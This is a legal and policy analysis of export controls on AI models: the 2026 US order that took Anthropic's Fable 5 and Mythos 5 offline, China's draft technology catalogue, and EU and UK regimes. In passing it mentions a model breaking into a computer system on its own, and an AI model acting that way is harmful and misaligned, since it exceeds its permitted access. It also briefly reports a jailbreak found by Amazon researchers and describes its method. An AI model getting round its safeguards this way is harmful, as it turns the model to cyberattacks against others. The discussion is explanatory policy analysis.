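Approval often comes with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for certain chips sold to China. A company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must vet its own customers to stop barred parties from using the chips remotely, and every shipment must be tested before it leaves the United States. The exporter must keep its records for five years,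 which lets BIS check later whether it met the conditions.

BIS can bypass the published list by sending an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for named items. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

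### The general control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an export control entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accept certain security measures.

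Published weights were exempt because the EAR do not apply to published technology. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company, but not to post them online. BIS also exempted any unpublished model that was less powerful than the best published one, because controlling it would have denied foreign buyers very little.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to a summary on JD Supra. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations without effect for another 18 months, and some commentators wrote as if it had already been removed. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026 in the same rule that restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU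 Remote Access* (2026).

BIS did not replace the entry, so model weights probably fall into EAR99. An American developer could then sell a copy to most foreign companies without a licence, if neither the buyer nor the use is barred. The developers with the most valuable weights have strong commercial reasons not to sell copies, but these reasons may not apply to every company or last indefinitely.

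The November rule affects models indirectly, by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide computing power "to or for" companies headquartered in China, among others. The requirement applies above a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit.

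Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS reads "for" broadly, so the limit also counts computing power that a data centre rents to, say, a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese firm or provides it with one. The exporter needs a licence for the chips if it has reason to know of this arrangement and the total is above the limit. The Singaporean company still needs no licence for the model.

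### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had safeguards intended to block such use. A source close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

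Three days later, at 1 p.m. in Washington, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy obtained by Bloomberg. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

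The order applied to every foreign person in the world. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered allied governments, foreign students at American universities and many of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic was already blocking access from China.

Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable them for all customers to ensure compliance. Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A billing address does not show citizenship, and a business that builds a model into its own product may have users unknown to the developer. A licence application normally names its recipients, but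 Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could in theory have applied through BIS's online system. It instead sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), covered a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

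In exchange for the US lifting export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

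The undertakings resemble licence conditions, although there is no longer a licence. They also gave one company a federal duty to report, which Congress has not imposed on the industry. The scope of this duty is unclear, because "malicious activity" plainly covers a hacker's misuse of Fable 5 but may not cover a model breaking into a computer system by itself.

### What prompted the letter

Lutnick gave only a general reason in his letter. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. That risk doesn't explain why the government acted three days after a release it had known about in advance.

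*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way round Fable 5's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

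The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that it made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and agreed that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

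Other accounts concern who already had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

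Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Sacks denied any connection, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called.

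These accounts are mostly compatible. Security officials who already distrusted Anthropic's list of partners could have used Amazon's report as an opportunity to act. Worries about who had access probably played some part, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 alone would not obviously justify restricting Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. The jailbreak mattered too, since Fable 5 stayed offline after vetted organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

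It is unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to solve the problem first. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. The company's source said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat. Anthropic's statement that evening mentioned only verbal evidence from the government.

### Whether using a model is an export

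When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, they receive only text, and the model's weights stay on the server. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives source code or other technology. The law firm Mayer Brown noted on Mondaq that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

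The rule on deemed exports gives the government little support for treating access to Fable 5 as an export. It applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. Fable 5 users don't see the model's weights, code or design, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

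The government's best argument is that distillation could give a foreign laboratory some of Fable 5's ability without the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the same essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a skilled programmer works back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code. BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule despite that risk, so it needs a reason to treat models differently. One possible reason is that distillation can be automated on a very large scale, but BIS has not made this argument in a published rule.

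Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the export is the model's output. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working plan for a cyberattack might qualify. On this theory, a recipe or a translated letter would not be an export, and a ban on all access would make sense only as a precaution in case safeguards failed. The two sides disputed how well the safeguards worked. In his letter, Lutnick also named the models, not their answers, as the controlled items, and he did not say which other controlled items the models would help anyone develop.

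The order had a firmer legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology and giving a foreign national access to them fits the deemed-export rule fairly well. Rozenshtein points out that applying the order to these employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The exemption of 26 June removed this problem for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5.

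In the November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access without having to classify it as an export. The licence requirement applies to shipping, re-exporting or transferring a chip, and whether a given transaction needs a licence depends on the chip's remote customers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing limits on physical shipments. For a model on a server in the United States, there is no shipment to which BIS could attach a similar condition.

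### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied first on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute that authorises the EAR. The section directs the Commerce Department to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required, and an is-informed letter fits that wording. Reuters reported that the department had never used the power before.

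Section 4817 applies to technologies the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public notice. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process before it acted. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asks on what basis the department could claim to skip it. In a real emergency the department would want to act before consulting the public, and the interim power looks designed for that. But if the department can identify a technology and control it in the same private letter, the notice requirement would have little effect.

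Section 744.22 of the EAR, the other provision cited, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for applying the section, but notes that BIS had never before used it to require a licence for every foreign person.

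The US government could reply that diversion can happen in any country, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Portugal. That risk is a reasonable argument for checking customers in third countries, but a much weaker one for cutting off the British government or Anthropic's own Canadian engineers.

Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR did not apply, because the regulations exempt software that is widely available to the public. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible, but Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code, so the millions of people who could use Fable 5 did not have a copy of it.

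Lawyers disagreed about the order as a whole. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before he had seen which provisions the letter cited. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The text of the regulations supports Bullock's doubts about ordinary users. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts also interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. They give more weight to views an agency has held consistently, and BIS had consistently held that remote use is not an export.

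### Congress and the customer's lawsuit

On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, as well as for exports of them, and punish violations. It is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The power would depend on a finding that the remote use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

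Rep. Lawler's office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". A court would not treat one member's statement or an unfinished bill as strong evidence of what a 2018 statute means, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt. But the sponsor's statement, the House vote and BIS's old opinions all support the reading that existing controls do not cover remote access. The bill was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, and it lapses in early January if Congress has not passed it. If enacted, it would only extend existing controls to remote use, and BIS has removed its only general control on models.

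Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and lost access because it employed developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and that no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

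Legion's case faced two obstacles apart from its merits. First, Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic, so Legion had to show that the government had caused its loss. Its complaint stressed that Anthropic had not independently decided to cut Legion off. Second, the 2018 statute exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it explained its decision badly.

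Legion dropped the suit in July, after its access returned and before any judge had ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful, so BIS could send another letter on the same legal theory without a ruling against it.

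### A strong power with no published standard

The order worked faster than any other power described so far. It removed a product from worldwide use in under five hours, and BIS did not have to show that anyone had broken a law. If Anthropic had applied for an ordinary licence, the government could have taken 90 days to decide, five times as long as the whole episode.

BIS acted quickly partly because it skipped review by other departments. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement without the approval of the departments that would later review applications under it. Skipping review makes sense for a single shipment of chips about to leave a port. It is harder to justify when the order affects hospitals, banks and allied governments that rely on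 the product, and when other departments may know more about those effects than BIS does.

The public learned what the letters contained mainly because journalists obtained copies. When Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he also cited, without elaborating, a commitment by Anthropic to work on protocols and standards. His public announcement of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, again refers to an evaluation of diversion risks. Some of the technical evidence may need to stay secret, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it, but that does not justify withholding the test that a developer has to meet.

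Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies two tests that the government might have been using. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something that other available models do not. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, regardless of what other models can do. Anthropic's defence that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws is a good answer to the first test but irrelevant to the second. The first test is fairer to the company, but it requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to apply and would cover nearly every frontier model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This sounds like the first test, but other developers cannot measure their own models against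 one company's product.

OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request, although it had received no known export order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. Kessler said in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside Trump's voluntary review. One person told Axios that the result was a de facto licensing regime, which seems right, at least for the few companies near the frontier.

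The threat may become less effective with use. William Reinsch, who once ran the US export control system, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as he says happened with satellites and night-vision equipment. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. But Reinsch also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology leak to rivals, and he doubts any technical fix for jailbreaks will last. In his view, neither Anthropic's promises nor the government's order could have solved the problem for long.

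BIS could set a standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary classification 0Y521, which BIS uses for sensitive items that no other entry covers. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite and aerial images with neural networks. If BIS did the same for models, it would have to publish the technical features that trigger a licence requirement, and every developer could check its model against them. The entry would not settle whether remote use is an export, so it might bind only companies that send weights abroad or show them to foreign staff.

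## Export controls on AI models in China, Europe and elsewhere

China is preparing a general control on model weights much like the one the United States removed in November 2026. Its Ministry of Commerce proposed the control in October, under a system it has mostly applied to industrial know-how such as rare-earth processing and battery manufacturing. The European Union and the United Kingdom also have broad export laws, but their control lists do not name model weights.

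### The catalogue and the two-stage licence

Chinese law classifies technology exports as prohibited, restricted or free. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish a catalogue of the first two groups. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), describes a short list of technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances and a much longer list of restricted ones. The catalogue is separate from China's two lists of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A company exporting a technology outside the catalogue normally only has to file its contract, within 60 days of the contract taking effect.

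China requires exporters of restricted technology to apply twice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). An exporter must ask the local commerce bureau for a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign party. Commerce and science officials jointly review the request and have 30 business days to decide. Once it has the letter, the exporter can negotiate and sign a contract, and then applies for an export permit. The ministry has 15 business days to decide, and the contract cannot take effect without the permit.

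The official stages can therefore take about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. Because the first application comes so early, officials can stop a deal before either side has committed to anything. The procedure suits the sale of a production process to one known buyer better than it suits AI models, since a developer that posts weights online has no buyer to negotiate or sign a contract with.

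The best-known use of the catalogue against a deal concerned TikTok. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless its owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The new entry covered technology for recommending content based on users' data, which TikTok uses to choose videos, so ByteDance needed Chinese permission to transfer it to an American buyer. A planned deal with Oracle and Walmart fell through, although American court rulings against the ban and a change of president also contributed. Adding the entry during the negotiations gave the ministry a veto without its having to refuse a licence.

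### What the October 2026 draft covers

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI technologies would be listed as prohibited and 17 as restricted, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

For the most capable models, developers would need a licence to export the weights and the unpublished technology behind them. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this includes source code, model architecture, methods of making training more efficient, and important checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

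- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

The first test matches the threshold in California and New York. No Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to meet it, and the largest used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

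The two tests give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards its training computation:

6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well over the parameter threshold but used only about a sixth of the computation specified in the first test. A parameter count is therefore a suitable test for Chinese developers, who are short of chips and favour this design. However, the test is fairly easy to avoid, because a model with fewer parameters may perform as well as a larger one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models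 with two to three trillion.

The ranking test could cover a smaller model of that kind, but companies will find it hard to apply. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and existing rankings often conflict. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ranking is judged at the time of export. A model that nobody outside the company has used will usually have no public ranking by then.

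Other entries depend on training data. The draft prohibits the export of models provided as services if they were trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restricts the export of those trained on "important data". Important data broadly covers information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The restriction does not apply if the important data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions. The control can apply to the weights even when the data stays in China.

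The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agent systems used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. It would require licences for technology above certain performance levels that lets agents plan tasks, use tools or work together. The entries on clusters cover methods of connecting more than 10,000 AI chips, scheduling their work and keeping the cluster running when some chips fail. The draft would also prohibit exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of some AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

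The Ministry of Commerce says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In ChinaTalk's view, the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters primarily protect intellectual property. The ministry intends to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which supports that view. When a better model appears, an older one loses much of its commercial value but keeps any ability to help with cyberattacks.

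### The duty to register in the meantime

Under the draft, exporters have had to register any export of the 40 technologies in advance since 16 October, as well as exports already under way on that date. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases.

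The form covers the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). It also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to sharing code within a corporate group. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a reporting duty, and suggests that the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

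Registration also applies to company takeovers. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and China forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. Under the revised catalogue, the ministry could require an export licence for a similar deal, even if the company had first moved its headquarters abroad.

Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) attributes this to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. "Approval" in the title may be too strong, since registration is not a licence. DeepSeek had not released a model with more than two trillion parameters, so it may have registered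 because of its ranking, a future model, or caution.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described it as a consultation draft on 3 December, and no final list is known to have been published. Companies have to register these exports, but the proposed bans and licence requirements do not yet apply.

### Whether using a model is an export

China's Ministry of Commerce has been clearer than the US government about whether remote access to a model counts as an export. In its published answers on the draft, the ministry says the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Access through a website, an app or an API transfers neither the weights nor the ability to run the model, so the ministry places it outside the controls, even when the model is restricted.

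| What the developer does | China, for a restricted model under the draft | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers foreign users from servers at home | No export licence | None under BIS's older advice, but the June order required one for two Anthropic models |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | An export, but probably no licence for most destinations |
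| Sends the weights to a foreign customer | Licence | An export, but probably no licence for most buyers |
| Publishes the weights | Licence, possibly automatic | Outside the export rules |

A Chinese developer can therefore plan its business around a stated rule, whereas Anthropic learned only through a phone call from the government that foreign access to its models needed a licence. The Chinese answer still has gaps. It refers only to restricted models, so it is unclear whether foreigners may use a prohibited one, such as a model trained on core data. It also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device, although their weights do leave China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that calling a product an on-device model is enough to qualify for this exclusion.

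Whether a government should control foreign use of a model, or only copies of its weights, depends on what it is trying to prevent. A government that wants to keep a technology within its borders can reasonably let foreigners use the model while controlling the weights. The distinction matters much less if the concern is cyberattacks, because an attacker may need only the model's answers. The June order was aimed partly at cyberattacks, and a Chinese rule that exempts all API access would do little to prevent them.

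Even a government that cares only about keeping its technology has some reason to worry about remote use, because foreign rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers. Foreign developers could do the same with Chinese models, but Beijing is probably less concerned about this at present, since many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights publicly.

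### Europe, the United Kingdom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Most Western control lists start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states agree which weapons and dual-use items to control. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia and nearly all EU countries, but not China. The lists have no legal force until members write them into their own law, and every change needs unanimous agreement. Because Russia is a member, agreement has been hard to reach since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so several members have introduced national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

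The Wassenaar lists have no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. The United States is the only member known to have listed them nationally, and it has now removed that control. The closest entry, added in 2013, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which is roughly code that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. A model built solely to write such code might be covered, but a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking probably is not, because its developer did not specially design it for that.

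The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, copies the Wassenaar lists into its Annex I. It defines export to include sending software or technology electronically, or making it available in electronic form, to somebody outside the EU. A French developer that let a Brazilian company download its model's weights would therefore be exporting them. If the company could only send questions to the model, the developer could argue that it had made the answers available, not the software. This argument matters little in practice while Annex I does not list weights. The European Commission added quantum computers and several other technologies in 2025, some without formal agreement at Wassenaar, but not AI models.

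European authorities can still restrict exports of an unlisted item. Under Article 4, a national authority can tell an exporter that it needs authorisation because the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. This works much like an American is-informed letter, though the permitted grounds are narrower than those BIS relied on in June. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and other member states can then apply its list to exports from their own territory. France could in principle use Article 9 to control the weights of a French model without waiting for the rest of the EU. No member state is known to have controlled model weights this way.

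The United Kingdom has kept similar lists and end-use controls since leaving the EU. In 2024 it used its national powers to control quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. It could therefore add model weights without a Wassenaar agreement, but it has not done so.

### Published weights and control before publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an export licence can no longer control who gets them, because a company in a sanctioned country can download them from any site that hosts a copy. American, European and Chinese rules therefore exempt technology that is already public. In the EU and the UK, software counts as public if people can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and ordinary copyright terms do not count as restrictions.

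The American rule of January 2025 gave developers a reason to publish their weights, because doing so avoided the need for a licence. China's draft creates a similar but short-lived incentive. ChinaTalk points out that weights made public before the catalogue is final will stay outside it, so developers have reason to rush out models above the thresholds.

Export control can still apply before publication, when one company holds the only copy and has to decide whether to release it. China's draft takes this approach by exempting technology that is already public, while an open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence. The interim registration duty also comes before release. MiniMax registered models it had not yet released, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, which cites Reuters.

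A European government has already applied export controls to the publication of a scientific paper. In 2012 the Dutch authorities told Ron Fouchier, a virologist, that he needed an export licence to send an American journal his study of how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest and published only after he got it. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, because the exemption for public information did not cover information that he had yet to make public. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 because Fouchier, having received his licence, no longer had a sufficient interest in the case. This left open the question of whether he had needed a licence.

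Other countries would find this harder. The UK's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers use export controls to regulate the publication of information only to the extent necessary. The United States would have to narrow its exemption for published technology and then defend the change against a free-speech challenge.

An automatic licence may not prevent much either. The Ministry of Commerce says qualifying exports can essentially go ahead as soon as the company reports them, so the licence is closer to a notification duty. Officials would know that a release was coming and could object informally, but nothing published so far requires them to test whether the model is dangerous. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details, so it may still be able to refuse a licence.

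A licence also binds only developers within one country's jurisdiction. If the United States stopped an American company from publishing its weights and a Chinese company published a comparable model three months later, the American licence would have delayed public access to such a model by three months. Controls before publication are therefore most useful for a model well ahead of anything already public. For other models, a government may still be able to protect the training code and data, which most developers keep private even when they publish weights. That would make it harder for a foreign rival to build the next model, but it would not stop anyone from misusing the current one.

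## Which bodies hold the powers and how they check what they are told

A government can enforce a reporting duty or a licence condition only if its officials can find out what the company did. In several countries, one body has the legal power to demand information, while the experts who could assess it work elsewhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cut off foreign users' access to a model by letter, but it leaves the technical analysis to a testing centre that cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The UK employs some of the world's most experienced model testers, but they need each developer's permission to test its models.

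| Body | Can demand | Can inspect or test | Can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | Documents and any information needed to judge compliance | Models, including code and weights | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California: Cal OES | The reports SB 53 requires | Nothing | Nothing |
| California: Attorney General | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Whatever a subpoena or court order reaches | Nothing directly, but can sue for penalties |
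| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | Disclosure statements, reports and further information | No power to test models | Can make rules |
| Illinois: Attorney General | Incident reports | Relies on outside audits from 2028 | Nothing directly, but can sue for penalties |
| US: BIS | Licence applications and export records | Exporters' records; foreign buyers' sites, with consent | Licence requirements, including by letter |
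| US: CAISI | Nothing | Models, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| China: CAC | Security assessments and explanations of data and algorithms | Models, before public release | Correction, suspension or blocking |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Risk assessment results and other documents | Premises and records, if it suspects a breach | An end to the breach |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Nothing | Models, if the developer agrees | Nothing |

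### Requests, evaluations and orders in the EU

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by asking a model provider for the documents the act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider is still responsible for what they write.

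If the company's answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In that case the office doesn't have to show that the company's documents were inadequate, so the company can't delay testing by sending more.

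Under the July 2026 regulation on procedure, the European Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the access it needs for a test, so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow to be useful. It can also appoint outside experts, but must first consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object that an expert is not independent but has no say in who is appointed.

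The European Commission's orders to providers come last. *Article 93* calls them requests for measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission can tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A separate power to require compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and EU representatives, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the AI Office lacks the staff to run an evaluation, it will therefore find it hard to order a particular safety fix, though it can still seek a fine for breaching Article 55 or restrict the model.

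A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding before closing the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their conduct.

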